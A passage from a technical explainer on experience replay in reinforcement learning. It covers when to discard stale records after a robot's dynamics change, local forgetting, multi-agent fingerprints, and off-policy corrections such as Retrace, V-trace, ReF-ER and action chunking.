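| Motors alternate between full and half strength | 481 | 290 | −191 ± 17 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | −201 ± 25 |

The last row shows the effect of a small buffer on its own. If an operator discarded old records as a precaution and nothing changed, the robot's performance would fall by about a fifth.

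In the alternating condition, the motors switched every 20,000 frames. Each record covers two frames, so each phase exactly filled the 10,000-record window. Just after a switch, that window held only records from the phase that had ended, while the full buffer also held records from earlier phases like the one starting. A 20,000-record window lost less.

Yang, Thompson and Konidaris also tried a buffer that preserves a varied mix of past experience, modelled on the WMAR method. It had the highest average in all three conditions with a change: 387 with weak motors, 418 with a dead motor and 484 with alternating ones, although its lead over the full buffer in the last condition was negligible. With no change it scored 816, less than the full buffer but more than the newest 10,000. Keeping a varied sample may be a reasonable choice when the operator doesn't know whether a change will last.

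Two more controls help explain the benefit of discarding old records. These runs started from a separate set of checkpoints, so their scores differ from those above.

| Strategy | Motors permanently at half strength | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Full buffer | 220 | 487 |
| Newest 10,000 records | 288 | 287 |
| Random 10,000 from the whole history | 128 | 249 |
| Clear once, when the motors first change | 425 | 312 |

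The random sample did worse than the full buffer in both conditions, so having fewer records does not explain why the newest records did better after the permanent change. Clearing the buffer once did even better after that change, though with a large standard error of 66. One likely reason is that this learner had the full buffer until the change and kept all its new records afterwards. The learner with the window had already trained on too little data for 40,000 frames, and its buffer never grew. But clearing once requires knowing when the change happened, and it lost 175 points when the old motor strength later returned.

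Discarding records of dynamics that later returned consistently lowered scores across settings. The loss was 126 points on Cheetah, a simulated running robot, and 123 with TD-MPC2, a different algorithm that also learns a model. It was 222 when the friction in Walker's joints rose and fell in a cycle. Discarding helped less reliably after permanent changes. It raised the score by 184 points on Cheetah after one motor failed, but by only 8 ± 15 with TD-MPC2, where three of five seeds improved. TD-MPC2 still scored about 800 with the full buffer after the damage, so it had less room to improve. When the ground gradually became more slippery, the gain was 94 ± 58, which is too uncertain to count as a benefit.

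Both algorithms learn a model of the environment. A model-free critic such as SAC's would also get wrong targets from outdated next states, but the experiments don't show how large a change it could tolerate.

### How large the change has to be

Discarding old records hurt performance when the motors permanently lost 10 or 30 per cent of their strength. In the runs from the separate checkpoints, it lowered performance by 154 points at a 40 per cent loss and raised it by 68 points at a 50 per cent loss. The runs from the original checkpoints also showed a gain at 50 per cent, but of 146 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. At a 70 per cent loss, every learner did too badly for the comparison to be very informative.

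A simple model shows why small changes don't justify discarding. Suppose the program estimates a single number, the distance the robot rolls per unit of motor command, by averaging N measurements. Each has noise with variance σ². A share ρ of the measurements predates the change and is off by an amount M. The average is then off by ρM, and its noise has variance σ²/N, so its expected squared error is

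ρ²M² + σ²/N

If the program averages only the newest w measurements, of which a share ρ_w is stale, the expected squared error is

ρ_w²M² + σ²/w

Discarding is better when the second error is smaller than the first, which happens when

(ρ² − ρ_w²) M² > σ² (1/w − 1/N)

The left side is the bias that discarding removes, and the right side is the noise it adds. Solving for M gives the smallest change that justifies discarding:

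M* = σ √[(1/w − 1/N) / (ρ² − ρ_w²)]

Suppose the buffer holds 50,000 records, 80 per cent of them stale, and the newest 10,000 are all fresh. Then 1/w − 1/N is 0.00008 and ρ² is 0.64, so M* is 0.011σ. If σ, the standard deviation of the noise in the measured distance, is 1 centimetre, the program should discard the old records once the change exceeds about a tenth of a millimetre.

That calculation treats every record as an independent measurement, but consecutive records share the same stretch of floor, the same load and nearly the same speed. If each episode of 500 steps counts as one measurement, N is 100, w is 20, and the threshold rises by a factor of 22 to 0.25σ, or 2.5 millimetres. The correct threshold is probably between the two values, since an episode contains more information than one record and less than 500 independent ones, but the formula can't determine where.

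The formula also leaves out the fact that a network estimates many values and that the policy keeps changing which states it visits. It assumes that each estimate starts from nothing, but the network keeps what it has learned when the program clears the buffer. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris use the formula to explain why larger changes favour discarding old records, but they chose their threshold from the experiments.

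The formula is still useful for judging when to discard old records. Immediately after a change, nearly all records in both the buffer and the window are stale, so the left side is close to zero and switching to the window has no benefit yet. If the old dynamics have just returned, ρ_w can exceed ρ, and discarding old records makes the estimate worse however large M is.

Near the threshold, giving the old records less weight is better than either keeping them at full weight or discarding them. Suppose there are 40,000 stale and 10,000 fresh measurements. An ordinary average gives the stale ones a total weight of 0.8. When the change M is 0.011σ, averaging all the measurements and discarding the stale ones both give an expected squared error of 0.0001σ². Reducing the stale measurements' total weight to 0.4 lowers the error to 0.00006σ². For a change of 0.1σ, the best weight is only about 0.01,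 so discarding them is nearly as good.

Choosing that weight requires a measure of how much the change affected each record. Weighting by the model's prediction error didn't help after the permanent changes, though it did no harm when the old dynamics returned. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) proposes another measure, and more often replays the old records that the environment's change affected least. This should suit the warehouse with a new floor in half the building, where many old records are still good.

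### Deciding from the robot's own data

An age limit removes stale records efficiently only if they are older than the fresh ones. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris measure this with what they call the age–staleness AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random stale record is older than a random fresh one, counting ties as half.

After a single permanent change, every stale record is older than every fresh one, so the AUC is 1. Suppose instead that the robot carried light bins on Monday, heavy ones on Tuesday and light ones again today, with equal numbers of records from each day. Tuesday's records are stale, and they are older than today's but newer than Monday's. The AUC is therefore 0.5, and ranking records by age is no better than chance for choosing which to discard.

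As the researchers made Walker's motors switch more often, the average AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.53, and discarding old records went from a gain of 146 points to a loss of 287. At an AUC of 0.87 the effect was −19 ± 14 points, close to the point where discarding stops helping. Faster switching also gave the learner less time in each phase, so the AUC may not explain the whole difference.

A robot's operator often doesn't know which records are stale. The researchers therefore tried to infer it from how strongly each joint responds to commands. For each episode they computed

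K = Σ (v_{t+1} − v_t) a_t / Σ a_t²

where a_t is the command to the joint and v_t is its speed. If commands of 1 and −0.5 change the speed by 0.8 and −0.4, K is (0.8 + 0.2)/1.25 = 0.8. With motors at half strength, the same commands would give 0.4. The size of the change is one minus the ratio of the new response to the old, which is 1 − 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 here.

A statistical method splits the episodes into stretches with a steady response and marks earlier stretches as stale if they clearly differ from the last one. The program then recommends discarding the stale stretches only if the estimated AUC is at least 0.87 and the estimated size of the change is at least 0.40.

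The detector flagged the permanent halving of motor strength one episode after it happened in all five seeds. Its estimates of the size of the change averaged 0.43 instead of 0.50, and 0.35 instead of 0.40 for the smaller change, so both averages fell on the correct side of the threshold. But the program recommended discarding the old records in only three of the five runs where strength had halved. In one of the other two runs, the estimated size and AUC were both too low. In the other, the estimated size was large enough, but the estimated AUC was 0.47 instead of 1.

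The program chose the better strategy for 19 of 24 stored histories, which included alternating motors and smaller permanent changes. Discarding was better in all five runs with halved strength, so always keeping everything would have been right at most 19 times. The program might therefore be no better than that simple rule.

It also uses hindsight, because it divides the history into stretches only after the run is over. Its thresholds and the histories used to test it both come from Walker. The measured response also depends on what the robot is doing and what it touches, so it can drift even when the motors don't change.

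A maintenance log can supply some of this information more reliably. If a technician replaces the motors, the operator knows the date and whether the old ones will be reinstalled. If the robot carries heavy bins every December, the operator can move that month's records to separate storage in January and return them to the buffer the following December.

### Deleting only near new experience

When one part of the warehouse changes, only some records become stale, so an age limit removes too many or too few. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues studied this problem in a test where the learner gets no warning that anything has changed.

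The environment has two goals, T1 and T2. At first, T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives 2, so the best policy usually heads for T1. Then the reward at T1 drops to 1. After that, the learner starts every training episode in a small zone around T1 and cannot leave it, so it collects records of the new reward but none from outside the zone. The researchers then test it from starting points all over the environment, where it should now usually head for T2.

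A large first-in, first-out buffer keeps many old records in which T1 gives a reward of 4. A small buffer soon discards them, but it also discards every record of the rest of the environment, so the learner forgets how to reach T2 and its value.

When a new record arrives in their buffer, called LoFo for "local forgetting", the program finds all stored records whose starting states are within a set distance of the new record's. If there are already a maximum number of these, the program deletes the oldest. New experience near T1 therefore replaces old records near T1 without changing the rest of the buffer.

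The program also has to learn which states are near each other, because two camera images can look alike but show places far apart. At the start of training, a network learns from trips with random actions to map each state to a point, so that states one step apart are close together and others are far apart. The network doesn't change after that.

The first tests of the LoFo buffer used Dyna-Q, which trains Q-learning partly on experience from a learned model. In ten runs each on a version of Mountain Car and a small gridworld, only the learners with LoFo adapted and stayed close to the best possible performance. On Mountain Car, LoFo held about 30,000 records at the end, whereas the best ordinary buffer held all 4.5 million. In the gridworld, learners with very large ordinary buffers also did well for a while, but their performance fell as new records from the zone pushed out the old records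 from elsewhere.

LoFo also let DreamerV2 and PlaNet, two methods that plan from images, adapt on a simulated robot arm. With a large ordinary buffer, DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, which is the average if half the records there still showed the old reward of 4 and half showed the new reward of 1. That is more than the 2 available at T2, so the learner still preferred the wrong goal. For the average to fall below 2, fewer than a third of the records at T1 could be stale. With a small buffer, DreamerV2 predicted the reward at T1 correctly but forgot the reward at T2. With LoFo, it predicted about 1 at T1 and remained accurate elsewhere.

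DreamerV2 and PlaNet train on sequences, so deleting single records would leave gaps. The program instead blanks out the old reward and keeps the rest of the record, including the information about how the arm moves, which the change in reward did not affect.

If the operator knows the new reward rule, relabelling is simpler and corrects the whole buffer at once. Local forgetting is for changes the robot discovers by itself. It corrects only the places the robot revisits, so if the floor changes in an aisle the robot avoids, the stale records of that aisle stay in the buffer. It also ignores which action a record contains, so a robot that drives straight through a junction many times could push out its only record of turning left there.

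Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. They point out that a change in dynamics can also alter which states are near each other, which would require the program to keep updating its measure of distance. Local forgetting also deletes records that would become useful again if the old conditions returned.

### When other learners are the changing environment

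If a second robot works in the same aisles and is also learning, the first robot's environment changes with every update to the second. If the second robot used to wander at random and now reliably gives way, a stored record of a collision with it at a junction is stale, even though the floor, the motors and the reward are the same.

Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in the war game StarCraft, using battles in which teams of three or five soldiers fight game-controlled teams of the same size. Each soldier learns its own action values from what it can see and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Earlier researchers had responded to the problem by using a short buffer or none.

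As one remedy, Foerster and colleagues weighted each record by the importance ratio of the teammates' actions, excluding the learning agent's own actions. These weights become very uneven as the teammates settle on their policies. Suppose each of two teammates once chose among five actions at random and now chooses one of them 98 per cent of the time. The chance that both took their now-preferred actions in an old record is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Each such record gets a weight of (0.98/0.2)² ≈ 24, so together they account for 96 per cent of the total weight. Foerster and colleagues shrank and capped the weights to limit this, which introduces some bias.

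The other remedy keeps all the records and adds a "fingerprint" to each one. The fingerprint gives the number of training rounds completed and the exploration rate (the share of actions that soldiers choose at random) when the record was made. The network also takes these two numbers as inputs, so it can learn that a position was worth little early in training, when teammates acted mostly at random, and is worth more now. The fingerprint only has to distinguish the teammates' policies that occur in the buffer, so it doesn't need to describe them in full.

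Ordinary replay did better than no replay in every test, despite the stale records. With a network that receives only the current observation, the weights helped slightly and the fingerprint helped a great deal. Using both was no better than using the fingerprint alone. With a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier in the episode, the fingerprint still helped teams of five, but neither remedy helped teams of three. A recurrent network can partly infer the stage of training from the episode itself, because erratic movement by the soldiers indicates an early episode.

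The fingerprint also has drawbacks. After the teammates stop changing, the network has to learn that many different fingerprints mean the same thing. An old record directly trains only the estimate for the old teammates, so it helps only as far as the network generalises from them to the current ones. The exploration rate also follows a schedule set in advance, so a teammate that changes its behaviour suddenly, for example after a software update, would need a different signal. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to detect such changes during training.

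The same idea could help a single robot whose conditions alternate. If every record includes the bin's weight, the critic can learn separate values for heavy and light loads, and neither set of records goes out of date when the load changes.

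## Skipping or reweighting records from earlier policies

One-step targets can use records from any policy, but targets that sum rewards over several steps also include rewards from the old policy's later actions. The learner can correct for those actions, but each correction method adds noise, slows learning or introduces a new bias.

Suppose the warehouse robot drives up an aisle to a junction, where a right turn earns 1 and a left turn earns 0. The old policy turned right 20 per cent of the time, and the current policy does so 80 per cent of the time. Without discounting, driving up the aisle is worth 0.8 under the current policy.

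A one-step target for the aisle uses the critic's estimates for the two turns, weighted by the current policy. Once those estimates are accurate, the target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8. A two-step target uses the reward the robot earned at the junction. That reward averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 over the old records, however many the buffer holds.

### Full importance weights

The learner can remove this bias by multiplying each recorded reward by the importance ratio of the turn that produced it. A right turn has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a left turn has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The weighted average is 0.2 × 4 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 × 0 = 0.8, the correct value.

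Reweighting makes the estimate noisier. The ratios average 1, and their variance is 0.2 × (4 − 1)² + 0.8 × (0.25 − 1)² = 2.25. The effective sample size is therefore 1/(1 + 2.25), or about 31 per cent, of the number of records.

Longer targets are much worse because the learner has to multiply the ratios of all the later actions. With five such junctions in a row, a trip that turns right every time has a weight of 4⁵ = 1,024, but only one old trip in 3,125 does so. The effective sample size falls to 0.3 per cent, and a buffer of 1,000 old trips would probably contain none with five right turns.

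*Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Munos et al., 2016) gives a rough limit for long sums. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the sum's variance can stay finite only if each ratio's variance is below 1/γ². At γ = 0.9 the limit is 1.23, well below the 2.25 at the junction.

### Retrace

Munos and colleagues propose a correction called Retrace, which never lets a ratio exceed 1. It changes the estimate for a stored action by a step towards

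Q(s₀, a₀) + δ₀ + γc₁δ₁ + γ²c₁c₂δ₂ + …

where δₖ is the one-step TD error at step k:

δₖ = rₖ + γ × (average of Q(sₖ₊₁, a) over the current policy's actions) − Q(sₖ, aₖ)

The factor cₖ determines how much of the later experience counts. In Retrace it is λ × min(1, π/μ), where π is the probability of the stored action under the current policy, μ is its probability under the behaviour policy, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. Several older methods use the same sum with a different factor. The table shows each method's factor at the junction when λ = 1.

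| Method | Factor c | Right turn | Left turn | Guaranteed to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full importance weights | π/μ | 4 | 0.25 | for any old policy |
| Q(λ) with off-policy correction | λ | 1 | 1 | only if the policies are close |
| Tree backup | λπ | 0.8 | 0.2 | for any old policy |
| Retrace | λ min(1, π/μ) | 1 | 0.25 | for any old policy |

The guarantees apply to the average update of a critic that stores its values in a table. Munos and colleagues proved that if c lies between 0 and the full ratio, each round of these updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and the critic's values converge to the current policy's true values. This works at the junction because Retrace compares each reward with the estimate for the turn the robot made. Once the critic values a right turn at 1 and a left turn at 0, the TD errors there are zero, so the factors don't change the one-step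 target of 0.8.

However, truncating the ratios slows learning. Before the critic has learned anything about the turns, the average Retrace target for the aisle is 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.2, whereas full importance weights would give 0.8 immediately. If q is the current estimate for a right turn and the estimate for a left turn is 0, the Retrace target averages 0.2 + 0.6q. This is closer to the correct value of 0.8 than the one-step target, 0.8q, until q reaches 1 and both are correct.

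The speed also depends on how closely the policies agree. If every state resembled this junction, c would average 0.4. Reducing the error a hundredfold at γ = 0.9 would then take about 27 rounds of updates by Munos and colleagues' formula, compared with 44 for one-step targets. If the old and current policies were identical, nothing would be cut and one round would be enough. Tree backup cuts even then, because it multiplies by the action's probability, but it doesn't need the old policy's probabilities. If the buffer doesn't contain them, Munos and colleagues suggest estimating them from the data.

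"Safe and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning" tested Retrace on 60 Atari games with a version of DQN that replayed short sequences. Both Retrace and tree backup did far better than Q-learning early on and stayed ahead. Retrace scored highest on 30 games and tree backup on 15.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (2021) confirms that truncating the ratios at 1 removes an exponentially growing factor from the variance. But a low ratio early in a sequence then permanently reduces the weight of every later step. *Improving the Efficiency of Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning by Accounting for Past Decisions* (2021) criticises Retrace for this and proves convergence for more flexible rules, including one that limits only the product of the ratios to 1. If a left turn with a ratio of 0.25 precedes a right turn with a ratio of 4, Retrace gives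 the later steps a weight of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, whereas this rule gives them 0.25 × 4 = 1.

### V-trace

Retrace needs an estimate for every action. V-trace, which appeared with DeepMind's IMPALA agent in 2018, needs only one value V(s) per state. Its target is

V(s₀) + ρ₀δ₀ + γc₀ρ₁δ₁ + γ²c₀c₁ρ₂δ₂ + …

with δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ). Both c and ρ are importance ratios with an upper limit, usually 1. The limit on c affects how fast the critic learns, while the limit on ρ also affects which values it learns.

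At the junction, V settles where the average of ρ(r − V) is zero:

0.2 × 1 × (1 − V) + 0.8 × 0.25 × (0 − V) = 0, so V = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5

Right turns should have a weight of 4, but the limit of 1 prevents this, while left turns still get their correct weight of 0.25. V-trace therefore underestimates the junction's value no matter how much data it has. Retrace avoids this bias because it estimates the value of each turn separately, then averages the estimates using the current policy's probabilities.

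*Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) describes V-trace's result as the value of an "implied policy", which chooses each action with a probability proportional to the smaller of μ and π (when the limit is 1). Here the smaller number is 0.2 for both turns, so the implied policy turns right half the time. V-trace has this bias but less noise. After rescaling to an average of 1, its weights have a variance of 0.56 and an effective sample size of 64 per cent.

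| Treatment of old records | Value of the junction | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.2 | 100% |
| V-trace, limit of 1 | 0.5 | 64% |
| V-trace, limit of 2 | 0.67 | 42% |
| Full importance weights | 0.8 | 31% |

A higher limit reduces the bias but increases the noise. Performance got worse when Schmitt and colleagues raised the limit in an experiment where several agents shared a buffer.

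### Why V-trace needs fresh records

Schmitt and colleagues also proved that an actor trained with V-trace on old records alone can fail to reach even a locally optimal policy. Their counterexample has one state and two actions, worth 2 and 5. The old policy chose the better action 10 per cent of the time, and the current policy chooses it half the time.

In the actor's update, truncation multiplies each action's value by min(1, μ/π). The multiplier is 1 for the worse action and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the better one, so the worse action has an adjusted value of 2 and the better one has an adjusted value of 1. The actor therefore moves towards the worse action. As it does, the multiplier for the better action rises, until the two adjusted values are equal when the actor chooses the better action a quarter of the time, since 5 × 0.1/0.25 = 2. The actor settles there, with an average reward of 2.75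 instead of 5.

This proof leaves out the baseline that most implementations subtract from the action values to reduce noise. Any fixed baseline between 2 and 5 would make the worse action's adjusted value negative and the better one's positive, so the actor would learn the right choice. But a baseline doesn't correct the critic's bias. If the robot can choose between the junction and another aisle that always gives a reward of 0.6, V-trace's estimate of 0.5 for the junction makes the other aisle look better, although the junction is worth 0.8.

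Schmitt and colleagues' remedy is to add fresh records to every batch. The share α that is needed depends on how badly the old records distort the values. If both policies visit the state equally often, the condition in the two-action example is

α/(1 − α) > (2 − 1)/(5 − 2) = 1/3

so more than a quarter of the batch must be fresh. As the actor chooses the better action more often, its multiplier falls towards 0.1 and the required share rises to a third. A larger true gap between the actions lowers it. In practice nobody knows the true values, so the formula can't set the share.

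In experiments on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in simulated 3D environments, learning was stable with one fresh record for every seven replayed ones, and it used data more efficiently than learning without replay. Performance dropped significantly when every record in the batch came from the buffer. The best agents with replay reached a median score of 95.4 per cent of a human's, compared with 85.5 per cent for a similar method without it. On 57 Atari games, a single agent with the same mix of fresh and replayed data had a median score of 431 per cent of a human's after 200 million steps. The best earlier result listed for an IMPALA-type agent was 288 per cent.

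Zhang and Sutton's similar workaround adds the newest record to every batch so that the learner uses new discoveries sooner. Here, the fresh records also counteract a bias that more replay would not remove.

### Rejecting records by state

If a buffer contains records from very different policies, fresh records may not be enough. Schmitt and colleagues tested this by simultaneously training ten agents with different settings and a shared buffer of 10 million records. With V-trace and fresh data alone, these agents did worse than agents without replay.

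To reject unsuitable records, the learner compares the current policy with V-trace's implied policy at each stored state. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. If the divergence exceeds a threshold, the learner skips the record for both the critic and the actor. Multi-step sums that reach such a state stop there, and the critic's estimate replaces the remaining rewards.

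At the junction, the implied policy turns right 50 per cent of the time instead of 80, so the divergence is 0.19. If the old policy had turned right 60 per cent of the time, the implied policy would do so 75 per cent of the time and the divergence would be 0.007. A threshold of 0.1 would reject the first old policy's records and keep the second's.

This test depends on all the action probabilities in a state, not on which action the robot took. Schmitt and colleagues warn that a test based on the ratio of the stored action would add bias. For example, if the learner skipped every record with a ratio below 0.5, it would skip all the left turns at the junction and keep all the right turns. The estimated value of the junction would then rise to 1.

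With the state-based test, sharing a buffer became an advantage. The median DMLab-30 score rose to 97.2 per cent, compared with 95.4 per cent when each agent had its own buffer. The shared buffer also needed a tenth as much memory as the separate ones.

### ReF-ER

Another way to deal with old records is to stop the current policy from moving too far away from them. Remember and Forget Experience Replay (ReF-ER), from Novati and Koumoutsakos, combines this with skipping:

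1. When the learner draws a record, it computes the importance ratio and stores the new value. The record is "far-policy" if the ratio is below 1/c or above c.
2. The learner sets the ordinary gradient of a far-policy record to zero, so the record's reward affects neither the critic nor the actor.
3. It adds a penalty to every update that pulls the current policy towards the policies stored in the buffer. The ordinary gradient has a weight of β and the penalty a weight of 1 − β.
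4. If more than 10 per cent of the buffer is far-policy, the learner lowers β slightly, which strengthens the pull. Otherwise it raises β.

The limit c starts at 5 and shrinks during training, to 3 after two million steps and about 1.7 after ten million, and the learning rate shrinks too. The policy can therefore change quickly at first, when a rough gradient is good enough, and later trains on records that nearly match it. The buffer holds about 262,000 records.

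Novati and Koumoutsakos combined ReF-ER with three algorithms on simulated robots, using five random seeds. ReF-ER made DDPG more stable and greatly improved its performance, especially on Humanoid and the four-legged Ant. With ordinary replay, DDPG's policy often swung between the most extreme actions it could take, even with a reduced learning rate. A low learning rate doesn't ensure that the policy stays close to the data, because a small change in a network's weights can produce a large change in its output.

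Skipping without the penalty worked poorly, because too many records had a gradient of zero. The problem is worst for robots with many joints. DDPG's exploration noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in these tests. If the policy's preferred action for one joint shifts by 0.2, a typical stored action has a ratio of about 0.6, which is within the range of 1/5 to 5. If all 17 of Humanoid's joints shift by that amount, the typical ratio is about 0.0002, and the learner would skip nearly the whole batch.

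The penalty keeps most of the buffer usable, so the learner rarely has to skip records. The penalty alone often gave good results, and adding the skipping rule improved them on the more complex robots. The third algorithm, V-RACER, uses V-trace with a limit of 1. It also needed the skipping rule to stop very large importance ratios from disrupting its actor. When Novati and Koumoutsakos used only the penalty, they had to cap the ratios at 1,000.

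ReF-ER learned more slowly than ordinary replay on two tasks, Swimmer and HumanoidStandup, where switching between extreme actions works well and there is little reason to hold the policy back. It also selects records by the ratio of the stored action, the kind of test that Schmitt and colleagues warn about. Suppose the old policy turned right at the junction 30 per cent of the time. Right turns have a ratio of 2.7 and left turns 0.29, so once c has shrunk to 3, the learner keeps the right turns and skips the left ones. A critic that estimates only state values would then overrate the junction. A critic with a separate estimate for each turn would be less affected, because the right turns still have the correct reward.

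### Weighting by how often the current policy visits a state

All these ratios correct for the choice of action in a given state, but not for the mix of states, which matters when the critic can't fit every state equally well. *Experience Replay with Likelihood-free Importance Weights* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2020) estimates weights that correct for states and actions together.

They proved a result that favours these weights. Suppose a critic's error is measured as its squared error averaged over some mix of states and actions. One exact update towards the one-step targets is guaranteed to shrink this error by the usual factor only if the current policy produces that mix. Under any other mix, the update can shrink the error by less or even increase it.

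The learner can't calculate that mix directly, so it keeps two buffers. A slow buffer holds a million records from many policies, and a fast one holds the newest 10,000. A network learns to distinguish their contents and outputs a weight w(s, a), an estimate of how much more common a state and action are in the fast buffer than in the slow one. The learner then multiplies the critic's loss on each record by

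w^(1/T) / (average of w^(1/T) over the slow buffer)

Raising the setting T makes the weights more even. Sinha and colleagues used T = 5, which greatly weakens the correction. In the earlier example with states A and B, it changes the correct weights of 0.25 and 4 to 0.76 and 1.32 before rescaling. The critic's single estimate then moves from 2 to about 3, instead of to 8 with full weights, but the effective sample size is 94 per cent of the actual sample size instead of 31 per cent.

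Even this mild correction helped on simulated robots. The table shows the average of the best scores reached in five runs. Sinha and colleagues give no TD3 scores for Humanoid, because the original TD3 failed to learn that task.

| Robot | SAC | SAC with weights | TD3 | TD3 with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,004 | 2,395 | 2,486 | 3,003 |
| Walker | 3,862 | 3,855 | 4,212 | 5,159 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,548 | 7,037 | 4,295 | 6,184 |
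| Ant | 3,138 | 3,857 | 2,969 | 3,864 |
| Humanoid | 5,515 | 6,436 | not reported | not reported |

On Humanoid, the critic's estimates also matched measured returns better, with the correlation rising from 0.41 to 0.74 and the rank correlation from 0.11 to 0.42. That comparison used only 20 trajectories per method, and each critic predicted the returns of its own policy.

The method needs no stored action probabilities, so it also works with TD3. It helps little once the policy stops changing, because the slow buffer then resembles the fast one. Sinha and colleagues saw this on Hopper late in training. They also found little gain from applying the weights to the actor.

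In their tests, ERE, which draws recent records more often, beat uniform draws with SAC on three of the five robots, by small margins, whereas Fan and Ramadge found a benefit on all five. Recency may therefore be a less reliable guide than a direct estimate of how well a record fits the current policy, although the two studies used different implementations.

### When uncorrected returns work anyway

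Many successful systems use uncorrected multi-step returns. *Reinforcement Learning with Action Chunking* (Li, Zhou and Levine, 2025) notes that large-scale systems commonly do so because it is simple. Uncorrected multi-step returns also let Rainbow benefit from a larger buffer on Atari, even though the larger buffer held older records.

This may be because the one-step target can be even less accurate early in training. At the junction, the true value is 0.8 and the uncorrected two-step target averages 0.2. The one-step target is 0.8q, where q is the critic's estimate for a right turn. q may start near 0, and the two-step target is closer to the true value until q reaches 0.25. That may take a long time if rewards are rare and far away. A recorded reward also reaches earlier states several times faster when the target spans several steps.

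The bias may be small. If the old policy turned right 70 per cent of the time, the uncorrected target would average 0.7 instead of 0.8. The bias is often this small when an agent learns from its own recent data. If the bias lowers the values of all the alternatives by a similar amount, the robot still makes the right choices.

These conditions are less likely to hold when the data comes from another source. Li, Zhou and Levine tested simulated robot arms on 25 tasks with rare rewards. Each agent first trained on a fixed dataset for a million updates and then collected a million records of its own. They compared two algorithms with different kinds of target. Best-of-N generates several actions similar to those in the data and takes the one the critic rates highest. FQL trains an actor to choose highly rated actions while staying close to the data. The table shows the final success rates.

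| Tasks | Algorithm | One step | Several steps, uncorrected | Action chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | Best-of-N | 63% | 50% | 86% |
| All 25 | FQL | 58% | 57% | 86% |
| Five with four cubes | Best-of-N | 12% | 0% | 73% |
| Five with four cubes | FQL | 3% | 36% | 77% |

Uncorrected multi-step returns helped FQL on the four-cube tasks, but they gave no overall benefit and made best-of-N worse. The Atari results may not apply to a robot with borrowed data.

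### Valuing sequences of actions

The last column of the table uses a method that avoids the bias without importance ratios. In action chunking, the actor chooses a short sequence of actions, and the critic estimates the value of the whole sequence. For a chunk of h actions, the target is

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ + γʰ Q(s after h steps, next chunk)

The current policy chooses the next chunk. The rewards in the sum now come from exactly the actions that the critic is evaluating. In the example, "drive up the aisle, then turn right" has a value of 1 and "drive up the aisle, then turn left" has a value of 0. The old policy affects only how many records there are of each. One-step targets can use old records safely for the same reason, and chunks extend this to several steps.

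Chunking also changes how the robot explores. Li, Zhou and Levine found that arms with chunked actions paused less and reached more varied positions early in training, so the higher success rates don't come only from removing the bias. Adding chunks to RLPD, which doesn't push the policy towards the actions in the data, lowered its average success rate from 67 to 61 per cent. *SEAR* (2026) also reports that adding chunks alone to a policy gives unsatisfactory results, and proposes further changes to the algorithm.

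The robot can't react to anything that happens during a chunk of actions. Li, Zhou and Levine used chunks of five actions in most tests. On tasks with three cubes, chunks of ten worked better. With chunks of 25, the robot learned quickly but its final performance was lower, and with chunks of 50 it never succeeded. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that fixed chunks improved on single actions but were still inefficient, so it lets the length vary.

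Removing the bias also depends on how the old policy behaved. Li, Park and Levine (2025) point out in *Decoupled Q-Chunking* that chunked targets are biased if the stored actions reacted to what the old policy saw partway through the chunk. Suppose a person blocks the right-hand aisle half the time, and turning right earns −1 when the aisle is blocked and 1 when it is clear. The old policy looked first and turned right only when the aisle was clear, so every record of "drive up, then turn right" shows a reward of 1, and the critic gives that chunk a value of 1. But a robot that commits to the chunk before it reaches the junction will hit someone half the time and earn 0 on average.

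They measure this problem by how much the outcomes would change if the robot replayed the recorded actions without looking. Let ε be the largest difference this makes to the probability of any set of outcomes. For rewards between 0 and 1, the critic's error in valuing the recorded behaviour is at most

ε / [(1 − γ)(1 − γʰ)]

With γ = 0.9, chunks of five actions and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 0.24, compared with a highest possible value of 10. With ε = 0.1, it is 2.4. The bound grows with ε but doesn't depend on how poor the old policy's choices were, whereas a poor old policy directly lowers an uncorrected multi-step target.

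*Decoupled Q-Chunking* keeps long chunks for the critic but trains the actor to output only the first part of each one. In the blocked aisle, the robot could then reach the junction, see the person and choose a new action. It may still drive there too often, because the critic continues to overestimate the value of the full chunk. On the six hardest environments of a benchmark for learning from fixed data, the method beat all the earlier methods that Li, Park and Levine compared it with.

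## Reusing old rollouts when training language models

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses no replay buffer. The model writes several answers, or rollouts, to a prompt, a grading program scores them, and the learner updates the model and then discards them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls this simple but inefficient in its use of data. It also notes that a new rollout needs only computing time, whereas a robot must act in the world to collect new experience.

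A language model writes each rollout one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) puts this generation at around 80 per cent of total training time. Tool use adds to the work of generating rollouts. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers questions with a search engine. With 128 prompts, eight rollouts per prompt and up to five searches per rollout, one round of training can need more than 5,000 searches.

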